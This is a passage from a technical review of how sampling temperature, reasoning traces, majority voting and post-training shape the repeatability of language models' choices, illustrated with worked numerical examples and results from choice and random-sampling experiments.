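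A stronger version of the argument requires a single distribution that generates the questions, traces and answers. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) assumes such a distribution, with human-written traces, and argues that uncertainty about the answer then cannot grow, on average, as more of the trace becomes known. For a model with reasoning on, the equivalent starting point is the mixture p(a|x). An answer that the experimenter forces before any reasoning does not come from that distribution. Even for answers that do, the result holds only on average. If most traces settle on A, an unusual trace that ends with the options evenly balanced leaves more uncertainty than there was at the start.

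### Temperature at every token

For a single-token answer, lowering the temperature always increases the leading token's odds over the other tokens, as follows from the power formula for odds. When the model writes a reasoning trace first, the decoder applies the temperature at every step, and the effects on the final choice can oppose each other.

A two-step case is enough to show this. Suppose the reasoning starts with either cost (probability 0.6) or safety (probability 0.4), and the model then answers. After cost it picks A with probability 0.55, and after safety with probability 0.05. At temperature 1, A has a choice rate of

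0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35

so the model picks B in 65% of runs. Greedy decoding takes cost first, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then A, because 0.55 is more than 0.45. It picks A every time.

At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of starting with cost rises to 69% and the probability of A after cost rises to 60%, which gives A an overall rate of 42%. A becomes the majority choice at a temperature of about a third, and its rate reaches 58% at 0.25. Raising the temperature above 1 also increases A's rate slightly in this example, to 37% at T = 2, because flatter probabilities make A more likely after safety.

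Lowering the temperature can also reduce agreement between final answers over part of the range, even though it makes each step more predictable. In this example, agreement drops from 0.545 at temperature 1 to 0.514 at temperature 0.5, because the choice moves closer to even before it becomes lopsided in the other direction.

When a model reasons before it answers, an experiment at temperature 0 shows only the answer that follows one trace, produced by choosing the most likely token at each step. The model may give that answer in only a minority of runs at temperature 1. The two spellings of "A" in the previous section caused a similar reversal because there, too, several token sequences led to the same answer.

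### Tokens, sequences and answers

Lowering the temperature is different from making likely whole texts more likely. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls equating the two a common misconception. The paper studies the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete sequence to a power α and rescales the results to add up to 1. Sampling every token at temperature 1/α gives a different distribution.

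The difference is in when the summing happens. A token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that could follow from it. Low temperature raises that sum to the power α. The power distribution raises each sequence to the power α first and then adds. The cost-and-safety example has four sequences:

- cost, then A: 0.33
- cost, then B: 0.27
- safety, then A: 0.02
- safety, then B: 0.38

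With α = 2 under token-level temperature, the weight for starting with cost is (0.33 + 0.27)² = 0.36 and the weight for starting with safety is (0.02 + 0.38)² = 0.16, so cost comes first in 69% of runs. Under the power distribution, the weights are 0.33² + 0.27² = 0.182 and 0.02² + 0.38² = 0.145, so cost comes first in only 56% of runs. With α = 4, the power distribution puts safety first more often than cost. In general, according to Karan and Du, the power distribution gives more weight to tokens with a few highly probable continuations, while low temperature gives more weight to tokens with many less probable ones.

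Earlier work from 2026, described in *Power-SMC* (2026), showed that the power distribution's rule for the next token is the low-temperature rule multiplied by a term for the likelihood of continuations. For α = 2, this term is the chance that two independent runs from that token would continue identically. It is 0.505 after cost and 0.905 after safety. Multiplying the low-temperature weights, 0.36 and 0.16, by these chances gives the weights above.

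Arzhantsev and colleagues object that sampling from the power distribution sharpens the wrong thing. Their alternative, marginal sharpening, first adds up the probability of each answer across traces and only then raises it to the power α. This is the single-token formula for odds, applied to the answer of the whole mixture. For the same example, the three methods give A the following choice rates:

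| | Each token | Whole sequence | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharpening | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| α = 2 (T = 0.5) | 42% | 33% | 22% |
| α = 4 (T = 0.25) | 58% | 31% | 8% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns converge on the same answer only because the most probable sequence here leads to the most probable answer. Suppose instead that one trace leads to A with probability 20%, and eight traces lead to B with probability 10% each, for a total of 80%. Sharpening whole sequences with α = 4 gives A 67%, because each trace leading to B is less probable than the one leading to A. Sharpening only the final answer raises B's probability above 80%.

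Users cannot get the power distribution from the temperature setting. Exact sampling would require a sum over every possible sequence, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm picks a random position in a draft, regenerates everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is. With α = 4, one base model solved 74.8% of 500 maths problems this way, compared with 69.0% at low temperature and 49.6% with ordinary sampling. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method with a different base model on 90 harder competition problems and found no benefit. The method solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6, while greedy decoding solved 11.1%. It is therefore unclear how far the accuracy gains generalise, but the mathematical difference between the two distributions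 does not depend on them.

### Mixed logit and irrelevant alternatives

If the answer is a single token, softmax still determines its probabilities once the reasoning trace is complete. Across traces, the choice therefore follows a mixture of logit models, which economists call mixed logit.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, define a mixed multinomial logit as a multinomial logit whose coefficients are random draws. The draws usually represent differences in taste across a population, such as when one consumer cares about price and another about speed. When there are finitely many types of consumer, economists call this a latent class model. For a language model, each reasoning trace corresponds to a type. A run whose reasoning focuses on price resembles a price-conscious consumer, and the next run of the same prompt may resemble a different type of consumer.

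Brownstone and Train (1999) note in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns* that mixed logits avoid the restrictive independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose half of a model's traces favour the train, giving it a weight of 99 and each bus a weight of 1, and the other half favour buses, with the weights reversed. If the only options are the train and a red bus, each gets 50% overall. When a blue bus is added, the odds of train over red bus are still 99 to 1 in the first kind of trace and 1 to 99 in the second, so IIA holds within every trace. But the traces that favour buses now divide their probability between two of them. Overall, the train gets 49% and each bus about 25%, so the odds of train over red bus rise from even to nearly 2 to 1.

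Reasoning could therefore produce sensible substitution between similar options even if the final token follows Luce's rule. If reasoned choices violate IIA, that alone does not show that preferences are incoherent or that the decoder departs from softmax.

This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute. McFadden and Train prove that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. They concede that the theorem gives no practical guidance on choosing a simple mixture. The label "mixed logit", like "plain logit", predicts very little unless something limits how the traces vary.

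In the economic version, consumers have their tastes before they see the menu, so adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. This holds for each type of consumer, and therefore for the average across types. But a language model writes its trace after reading the menu, so a third option that looks like a poor version of A could make traces that praise A more common and raise A's choice rate. An experiment that found such an increase would rule out any mixed logit whose traces and final weights stay the same when an option is added, and therefore the population interpretation.

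### Majority voting over traces

Self-consistency was originally a method for getting better answers, though some of the papers above use the term for measures of agreement. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled several traces for each question, instead of the single greedy trace that was usual at the time, then discarded the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model rose from 56.5% with one greedy trace to 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled traces.

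In terms of the mixture, the vote estimates which answer has the highest p(a|x). Counting is enough because each run draws a trace in proportion to its probability. When Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability of its full text, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 59.9%. One possible reason, given the formula, is that likely traces already turn up more often, so the weights count their probability twice. This is roughly whole-sequence sharpening with α = 2. Dividing out the effect of length made the weights nearly equal and restored accuracy to 74.1%.

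The estimate applies to the temperature used for the runs. In the cost-and-safety example, a vote over 41 runs at temperature 1 returns B about 98% of the time, although greedy decoding always returns A. At temperature 0.25, a vote over enough runs would return A. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, usually with top-k truncation, so their votes estimate the leading answer under those settings.

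Voting also makes a close choice look settled. In the first reasoning example, the model picks A 59.8% of the time and B 40.2%, so two single runs agree 52% of the time. A majority vote of 41 runs picks A about 90% of the time, so two such votes agree about 82% of the time. With 401 runs, the vote picks A more than 99.9% of the time, although the model is unchanged and still picks B in about two out of five runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the method's success to the law of large numbers, because if a correct answer has more than half the probability, the vote approaches 100% accuracy as the number of samples grows. The same law makes the vote converge on A even when the split is 51/49.

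This is often welcome for a maths problem, where the minority answers are errors. In a preference experiment the minority answers are part of the finding, so a researcher who reports only the most common answer removes the run-to-run variability from the data. With more than two options, the most common answer may not have a majority. According to the guide, an answer with a probability of 30% can win if the other answers are scattered, even though 70% of single runs would have chosen something else.

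## Experiments that vary temperature and count or compute choices

When a model answers with a single token, the logit gap determines the effect of temperature, so researchers can measure the gap directly, but if it writes text first, they have to change the temperature and repeat the runs. Researchers have done both kinds of experiment, but they measured different quantities, some of which barely change with temperature even when individual choices do.

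### How large the logit gaps are

The most direct measurements come from the portfolio experiment in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which tested twelve non-reasoning models in June 2026, seven with downloadable weights and five commercial. Each prompt described two portfolios by expected return (2% to 18%) and standard deviation (10% to 55%), asked for only "A" or "B", and ended with "I choose Option" so the next token was the choice. The temperature was 1 throughout, with no truncation.

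The experiment used the logits of the downloadable models for 680 pairs of portfolios. It tested the commercial models on 400 pairs, usually with 20 runs per prompt.

Every pair appeared in both orders, because many models favour one position. Suppose the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 2.0 nats when portfolio X is listed first, and by 0.4 nats when portfolio Y is listed first. Half the difference, 0.8 nats, is the preference for X, and half the sum, 1.2 nats, is the advantage of the first position. At temperature 1, this model picks X in 88% of runs when X is listed first and in 40% when Y is listed first.

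κ is the logit gap per unit of value, measured here in risk-adjusted percentage points of return. After this correction, estimates of κ range from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to 1.482 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. The table shows how often four of the models would choose the better portfolio at temperature 1, given their κ estimates and ignoring position effects. The last column gives the temperature at which each model would be as noisy as Llama 3.1 8B is at temperature 1.

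| Model | κ | Better by 1 point | Better by 5 points | Better by 10 points | Equivalent temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 51% | 55% | 60% | 1 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 57% | 81% | 94% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 59% | 87% | 98% | 10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 81% | 99.9% | >99.9% | 38 |

These models therefore have very different amounts of noise at the same temperature. If one portfolio is better by five points, Gemma 4 at temperature 2 still picks it in about 98% of runs, while Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.5 picks it in only 60%. At these settings, two runs would agree 95% of the time for Gemma and 52% of the time for Llama. A methods section that reports only "temperature 0.7" gives little indication of how repeatable the choices were.

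Model size alone does not explain the differences. Llama 3.1 70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B, but its κ is only 0.162. (Comparisons of models before and after post-training bear more directly on why some gaps are so large.)

The estimates of κ depend somewhat on the wording of the prompt and on which portfolios are compared. Across two rewordings of the prompt, κ changed by less than a factor of two within any downloadable model, which is small compared with the forty-fold range across models. For the main estimates, an algorithm selected the pairs of portfolios that would allow the most precise estimates of κ and risk aversion, which favours portfolios that are far apart. With randomly drawn pairs, κ was between 7% and 47% higher for all seven downloadable models. One likely reason is that logit gaps grow less than in proportion to differences in value. If so, predictions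 from the main estimates would somewhat overstate the noise in close choices.

### Near-ties are not always variable

One might expect choices to vary most when the two options are equally good. The experiment tested the extreme case by listing the same portfolio as both A and B. A model with no position bias would split its choices evenly.

For nine of the twelve models, the less favoured label received on average under 5% of the choices at temperature 1. For Qwen3 14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it received about 0.05%. Llama 3.1 8B was the most balanced, at roughly 58% to 42%. Most of these models would therefore give highly repeatable answers even when neither option is better.

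The influence of position depends on how much the options differ. For the seven downloadable models, the experiment compared the most likely choice in the two orders and counted how often the model favoured the same position both times:

- When one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk, this never happened in 1,260 comparisons.
- When the higher return came with higher risk, it happened in 14% of comparisons.
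- When the two portfolios had equal value according to the model's estimated preferences, it happened in 42%.

When a choice is close, the order of the options can determine which one the model picks, and the model can pick it repeatedly while the order stays the same. A researcher who gets 100 identical answers with the options in only one order cannot tell whether the option's content or its position produced that consistency.

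### Adding an inferior third option

The experiment also tested whether independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds across prompts, which the softmax formula does not guarantee. It added a third portfolio, clearly worse than the original two, and measured how much the log odds between those two changed (D, in nats). The score was 2/(1 + e^|D|), which is 1 when the log odds do not change and approaches 0 as the change grows.

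Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Converting these averages back gives typical shifts of about 2.7 nats for Gemma 4 and 0.16 nats for Llama. The conversion is approximate because the average score doesn't map exactly to the average shift.

The third option disturbs Llama more than Gemma 4 relative to κ, which is how strongly each model responds to the portfolios. Llama's shift of 0.16 nats is equivalent to about 4.2 percentage points of return, whereas Gemma 4's shift of 2.7 nats is equivalent to about 1.8 points. Llama looks far more consistent in nats because its logit gaps are small to begin with.

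The score also depends on temperature because the log odds do. With the same logits, Gemma 4 would score about 0.41 at temperature 2 and less than 0.01 at temperature 0.5. Sampling error further lowers the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so some of their apparent shift is due to chance. Their log odds in the three-option prompts come from 50 runs per menu, which gives a standard error of about 0.31 nats for a 70/30 choice.

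A fine-tuning test in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gives further evidence that scale matters. Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B were trained towards the same, nearly risk-neutral preferences, but with κ set to 1, 2 or 4. Their IIA scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50, respectively. Dividing the implied shifts by κ gives about 0.10, 0.14 and 0.28 points of return, so scale explains only part of the decline.

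### Reading probabilities and counting choices

The portfolio prompts force the model to choose with its first token. Otherwise, models often write a few words before naming an option, and the probabilities are then meaningful only where the choice appears. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, measured the probabilities at that point.

They asked GPT-4o to choose Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers, or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. They ran the prompt 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices, with the temperature set to 1. GPT-4o usually answered with a short phrase such as "I would choose Pampers".

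In each run, Sun and Zhang found the first token that settled the choice, which came sixth on average. They recorded the probability of each option at that point and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. They call the result "model belief" and the option the model actually named "model choice". (The word "belief" here only means a probability over options.)

At temperature 1 without truncation, the two must have the same average, because the choice rate averages over opening words just as it does over reasoning traces. The two measured demand curves were almost indistinguishable.

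The choices varied much more across runs than the probabilities did. If the probability of Pampers is 0.7, the probability measure is 0.7, while the choice measure is either 1 or 0. Averaged over the 16 prices, the variance across runs was 0.1109 for the choices and 0.0046 for the probabilities. Researchers would therefore need about 24 times as many runs to estimate a choice rate with the same precision by counting choices.

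These variances also show where the randomness entered. The variance of the choices equals the variance of the probabilities plus the average variance that remains once the probabilities are known. Differences in the opening words therefore account for about 4% of the variance in GPT-4o's choices, and sampling the deciding token accounts for the other 96%. This split may not hold for models that reason first, because a long reasoning trace is very different from a few opening words.

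More precise probabilities do not make the model's choices more repeatable. The choice variance implies that two runs of the same prompt would disagree about whether to buy Pampers 22% of the time, averaged over prices. Almost none of this disagreement occurred when Pampers cost less than Huggies. Disagreement peaked at 34 cents, where GPT-4o picked Pampers in about half of its runs and two runs would disagree nearly half the time.

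### What happens when the temperature changes

Sun and Zhang repeated the exercise at other temperatures for one price, 31 cents, where Pampers was the more common choice. Below temperature 1, the model chose Pampers more often than at temperature 1. Above 1, the shares moved closer together. The softmax formula predicts the direction of both changes.

The recorded probabilities changed less because they describe the distribution before temperature rescales it. They still became more even above temperature 1 because temperature also affects the opening words. So at temperatures other than 1, the average recorded probability may not match the choice rate at either the original or the new temperature.

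Sun and Zhang warn that changing the temperature can bias an average response as well as affect its variability. In their example of greedy decoding (temperature 0), a price cut that raises the probability of choosing Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51 switches every choice from Huggies to Pampers, while one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.49 changes no choices. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the first price cut mattered more.

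Helzner tested temperature across a wider set of decisions, using two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the model chose which insurance claim to forward for investigation. In the other, modeled on Daniel Ellsberg's ambiguity experiments, it chose among gambles on urns whose contents were fully or only partly known. Each task used 30 items and about 100 decision problems with two to four options. The model received each problem three times with the options in different positions, which gave about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. GPT-4o ran at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, and Claude ran from 0 to 1, the highest setting its provider allowed.

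The outcome was α, the sensitivity of choices to expected utility. The language model's beliefs and utilities were unknown, so the analysis estimated them together with α. The table gives the estimated change in α per unit of temperature, with a 90% credible interval (a range that contains the true value with 90% probability, if the statistical model is right).

| Model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
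|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o became less sensitive to expected utility as temperature rose in both tasks, with at least a 98% probability that the slope is negative. For Claude, the slope's interval includes zero in both tasks.

*Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), an earlier report on GPT-4o and the urn gambles, concluded that the difference between models was confirmed and that the model mattered more than the task. Helzner's later paper is right to be more cautious, because the experiment with Claude and the insurance claims could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or steeper. GPT-4o's slope on the same task was about 25, so the experiment could have missed an equally strong response from Claude.

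Claude's narrower temperature range makes this harder still. In the urn task, most of GPT-4o's decline came at the top of its range:

| Temperature | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated α for GPT-4o | 110 | 107 | 100 | 84 | 52 |

*Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* reports a 98% probability that α was higher at temperature 0 than at 1.5, but only a 79% probability that it was higher at 0 than at 1. If the GPT-4o experiment had stopped at temperature 1, the evidence for an effect in this task would have been much weaker.

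### Why the decline was smaller than the formula predicts

In the formula for a single-token choice, α is inversely proportional to temperature, so raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 should cut α to a fifth. In the urn task, α only roughly halved, from 107 to 52. Uncertainty in the estimates is unlikely to explain the difference, because even dividing the top of the first credible interval by the bottom of the second gives a ratio of 4.6, which is below the predicted 5.

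At temperature 0, where there is no sampling noise, a perfect expected-utility maximizer would have an infinite α, but the estimate was 110. It was finite because every departure from the fitted expected utilities counts as noise in estimating α, even a perfectly repeatable one. For example, a model that always picked the first option would give the same answer every time to a fixed prompt. But if the experimenter shuffled the options, its choices would look unrelated to expected utility, and α would be close to zero.

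Some apparent noise therefore remains at low temperatures that does not come from sampling. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.3 adds little to it, and the effect becomes visible only when random variation is about as large as these other departures. This would produce a curve that is nearly flat at first and then declines more steeply, as in the table. The statistical model cannot prove that this is the cause, but this explanation fits the pattern better than inverse proportionality does.

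The procedure also differs from the simple formula in that the model first wrote an assessment of every claim or gamble, at the same temperature as the later choice, and then chose among the assessed options. Helzner points out that temperature may have affected the assessments, the choices or both. A separate OpenAI model converted the assessments into numerical features and may have represented some distinctions poorly. The results are therefore evidence about the whole decision procedure and do not measure run-to-run variability directly. A fall in α could mean that repeated choices agree less often, but α alone does not give the agreement probability.

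### Why some results barely change with temperature

Many measurements are insensitive to temperature because they summarize a large number of choices, most of which are lopsided. In the portfolio experiment, the average preference gap in the downloadable models, after correcting for position, was 6.1 nats when one portfolio was better on both counts. It was 4.2 nats when return had to be weighed against risk, and 1.8 nats when the portfolios had equal estimated value. (The last figure is above zero because the value formula does not capture everything that affects the logits.) For gaps of exactly these sizes, two runs of the same prompt would disagree at the following rates:

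| Preference gap | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 nats | <0.01% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 4.2 nats | 0.04% | 3% | 19% |
| 1.8 nats | 5% | 24% | 41% |

Between temperatures 0.5 and 1, the first two rows hardly change, while disagreement in the third row rises from one in twenty pairs of runs to almost one in four. An experiment with mostly easy choices could therefore show no significant effect of temperature even if its few close choices became much less repeatable. Comparing majority choices would show no effect in any row.

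Accuracy can also stay the same when temperature changes how much a model's answers vary. Matthew Renze and Erhan Guven's *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024), an early and widely cited null result, tested models on multiple-choice problems and found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. This finding is useful for choosing a temperature for such problems, but it doesn't establish how often repeated answers match.

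Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions and always answers 80 of them correctly. At temperature 1, it answers another ten correctly 60% of the time and the last ten correctly 40% of the time, and whenever it misses one of these 20 questions, it gives the same wrong answer to that question. At temperature 0 it gets 80 + 10 + 0 = 90 right, and at temperature 1 it gets an average of 80 + 6 + 4 = 90 right. Accuracy is the same because the higher temperature loses an average of four correct answers in one group and gains four in the other, but two runs at temperature 1 give different answers to almost ten questions on average.

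Averages over preference questions also stay about the same if the close choices lean equally in both directions. If most of them lean towards the same kind of option, the average moves, as it did for diapers at 31 cents.

Rankings are more stable still. Mazeika and colleagues check the robustness of their utilities for 500 outcomes by correlating them across different versions of a question. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the correlations were high across seven languages, different option labels, changes in wording and other variations. Such a correlation is a good test of whether a model's priorities survive a change in the prompt, but it stays the same when all utilities are multiplied by the same positive number, which is what temperature does in a single-token choice.

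For example, three outcomes might have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 in logit units at temperature 1. At temperature 2, their effective values are 0, 0.5 and 1. The correlation between the two sets is 1, but the model picks the better of two neighbouring outcomes in 62% of runs instead of 73%, and the chance that two runs disagree rises from 39% to 47%. The logit rule therefore predicts a near-perfect correlation across positive temperatures, even though run-to-run variability can change substantially.

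## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

The portfolio experiment measured the size of logit gaps but could not show where they come from. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version tests this more directly. If post-training widens the gaps, two runs of the same prompt will agree more often at the same temperature. Whether a higher temperature can restore the base model's variability depends on how the gaps widened.

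### What training for reward does to the odds

Developers who train a model for reward usually also penalize it for moving away from a reference model, which is often the same model just after supervised fine-tuning. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives the standard objective. Writing β for the strength of the penalty, it is

average reward − β × KL(p, p_ref)

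where p is the distribution of the model in training and p_ref is that of the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over the answers y that the model in training gives. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the model gives more answers that the reference model would rarely give.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, state the distribution that maximizes this objective:

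p*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. One substitution proves it. Replacing r(y) with β·log(p*(y)·Z/p_ref(y)) turns the objective into β·log Z − β·KL(p, p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is largest, at 0, when p equals p*.

For a choice between two answers, training therefore adds the reward difference, divided by β, to the logit gap. If the reference model picks A 60% of the time, the gap is 0.41 nats. If A's reward is higher by 0.5 and β is 0.1, training adds 5 nats, and the model then picks A in 99.6% of runs. The probability that two runs agree rises from 0.52 to 0.99. A reward difference of 0.1 would raise A's rate to 80%. If the rewards are equal, the choice stays at 60/40.

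Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training that needs no separate reward model, has an optimum of the same form. The numbers above are only illustrative, because real training stops before it reaches the optimum and the units of reward differ between projects. But they show that a mild preference among raters can produce a nearly deterministic model.

### When a higher temperature can undo the change

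Some of the narrowing may come from the raters who compare answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argued in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that these raters have a typicality bias. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

Suppose the reward contains a term a·log p_ref(y), where a measures the strength of this bias, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The optimum becomes

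p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + a/β)

The training raises the probabilities in a single-token choice to the power 1 + a/β, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + a/β). With a = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the power is 2, and a 60/40 choice becomes 69/31. Sampling the trained model at temperature 2 restores the 60/40 split, along with the original probabilities of every other choice that training sharpened in this way.

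With other rewards, changing the temperature cannot restore the original split. If the reference model picks A 60% of the time but B's reward is 0.5 higher, the trained model picks B in 99% of runs. Temperature does not change which of two single-token answers is more likely, so it cannot make A the majority choice again. Even when training preserves the order of the options' probabilities, different choices may need different temperatures to restore their original splits. In the first example, a temperature of about 13 restores 60/40, while a choice whose rewards were equal needs a temperature of 1.

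For longer answers, the power applies to the probability of each complete answer. Karan and Du show that this differs from applying a temperature at every token, so changing the temperature setting cannot exactly reverse a typicality bias in the reward for whole answers.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

In the most detailed comparison of base and post-trained models, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to draw one answer at random from a distribution specified in the prompt, such as A with probability 70% and B with 30%. They repeated each prompt 200 times at temperature 1 and measured error as the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the answers and the target distribution. A model that always picks A has an error of 0.30 on the 70/30 target.

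GPT-4o did this. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages, it picked B all 200 times, so the instruction changed which option it gave but did not make its answers vary. When told to answer 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of runs, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

Changing the temperature would not help. In the probabilities that OpenAI's interface reports, the logit gap between A and B on the 70/30 target was 14.75 nats. Temperature divides this gap, and a 70/30 split requires a gap of 0.85 nats, so the temperature would have to be about 17. The interface allows at most 2, and at that setting B would still appear in only about one run in 1,600. Without the instruction to randomize, the gap was 6.5 nats, so the instruction made the choice less random.

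No single higher temperature would work for all the targets either. By the same calculation, the two leading options of a 50/30/20 target, which are 3.75 nats apart, need a temperature of about 7, and those of a five-way target need at least 56.

The decoder still draws each token at random, so Jang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from such results that the "draw does not exist". As they say later in the paper, the problem is that the decoder draws from the wrong distribution.

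### Base models and their successors

To test whether post-training was the cause, Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The table shows the average error over five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and three distributions over five numbers.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
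| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Post-training made sampling worse on average in all three families, although instruction tuning reduced Llama's error on the 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02. The base models were not good samplers either. Each had an error above 0.20 on two of the five targets, while a perfect sampler would have an error of around 0.05 by chance over 200 draws from five equally likely options.

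The prompts for the base models contained three worked examples because base models do not reliably follow instructions, while the instruction-tuned models received only the request. A second experiment removed this difference in prompts. Jang and colleagues took the change in weights between a base model and its post-trained version, added different fractions of it to the base model, and gave every resulting model the same prompt with examples. They also added 125% of the change, which goes past the released post-trained model. The table shows the average error and the average probability of the most likely answer before any temperature is applied.

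| Share of the change added | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, error | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo 2, top answer | 40% | 40% | 43% | 46% | 48% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5, error | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5, top answer | 59% | 61% | 64% | 70% | 85% | 95% |

This is better evidence than the first comparison because only the weights differ between columns. The prompt format accounts for little of the gap in Qwen2.5, where the error with the chat prompt was 0.54. Reducing the post-training update to a quarter is enough to return OLMo 2 to the error of its base model, but Qwen2.5 remains somewhat worse than its base model.

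OLMo 2's developers released a model from every stage of post-training, so the error can be compared across stages. (The weight experiment used the change from the first stage, supervised fine-tuning.) The average error rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Each stage started from the one before, so these results do not isolate the effect of DPO or reinforcement learning. Further training does not always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 that its developers trained further on code, without instructions, had an error of 0.168, slightly below the 0.203 of its base model.

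The clean before-and-after comparisons all involve small models. For larger models, Jang and colleagues could test only post-trained versions, and the results varied widely. The average error on the five targets was about 0.29 for GPT-5.4, 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.52 for GPT-4o. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers in 200 runs, and its most common answer, 73, appeared in only 11% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time.

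### Why step-by-step prompts failed

A model might do better if it worked through a sampling procedure before answering. Jang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with two prompts. In one, they told the model to go through four steps silently and report only the result, which lowered the average error from 0.52 to 0.43. The model wrote nothing before its answer, so no reasoning trace could have added randomness.

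With the other prompt, GPT-4o had to show its work by writing out the cumulative probabilities, picking a random number between 0 and 1, and giving the option whose range contained it. The average error was 0.48. On the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 means A, and GPT-4o wrote only numbers between 0.23 and 0.65, so it picked A every time even though it followed the procedure correctly. On two of the five-number targets, its answer usually did not match the number it had just written.

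Here the choice depended on the reasoning trace without becoming much more variable. The "random" numbers differed between traces, but they nearly always fell in a range that led to the same option.

### Free-text answers

Drawing at random is an unusual task, so these errors may not be a good guide to how models answer ordinary questions. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with its base model on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 1, and a program grouped answers that shared enough of their text. The ten answers formed an average of 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the post-trained model. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after.

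Temperature had some effect on how varied the post-trained model's answers were. At temperature 0.7, the average number of groups fell from 3.58 to 2.96. In a smaller test with five answers per question, all five were in one group for 62% of questions at temperature 0.3 and for 38% at 1.5. Even at 1.5, the model's answers were much less varied than its base model's at temperature 1.

The size of the difference depends heavily on the length of the answers. On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 tokens to 200 increased the post-trained model's average from 3.02 groups to 8.30. Longer answers share less of their wording, so the program puts them in separate groups even if they make the same point. When Liu grouped answers by similarity of meaning on a larger set of 790 questions, the post-trained model gave only one kind of answer to 79% of them. But the comparison with the base model groups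 answers by shared text, so it mixes changes in wording with changes in what the model claims.

Other recipes had much smaller effects. Liu also followed two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters through post-training:

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

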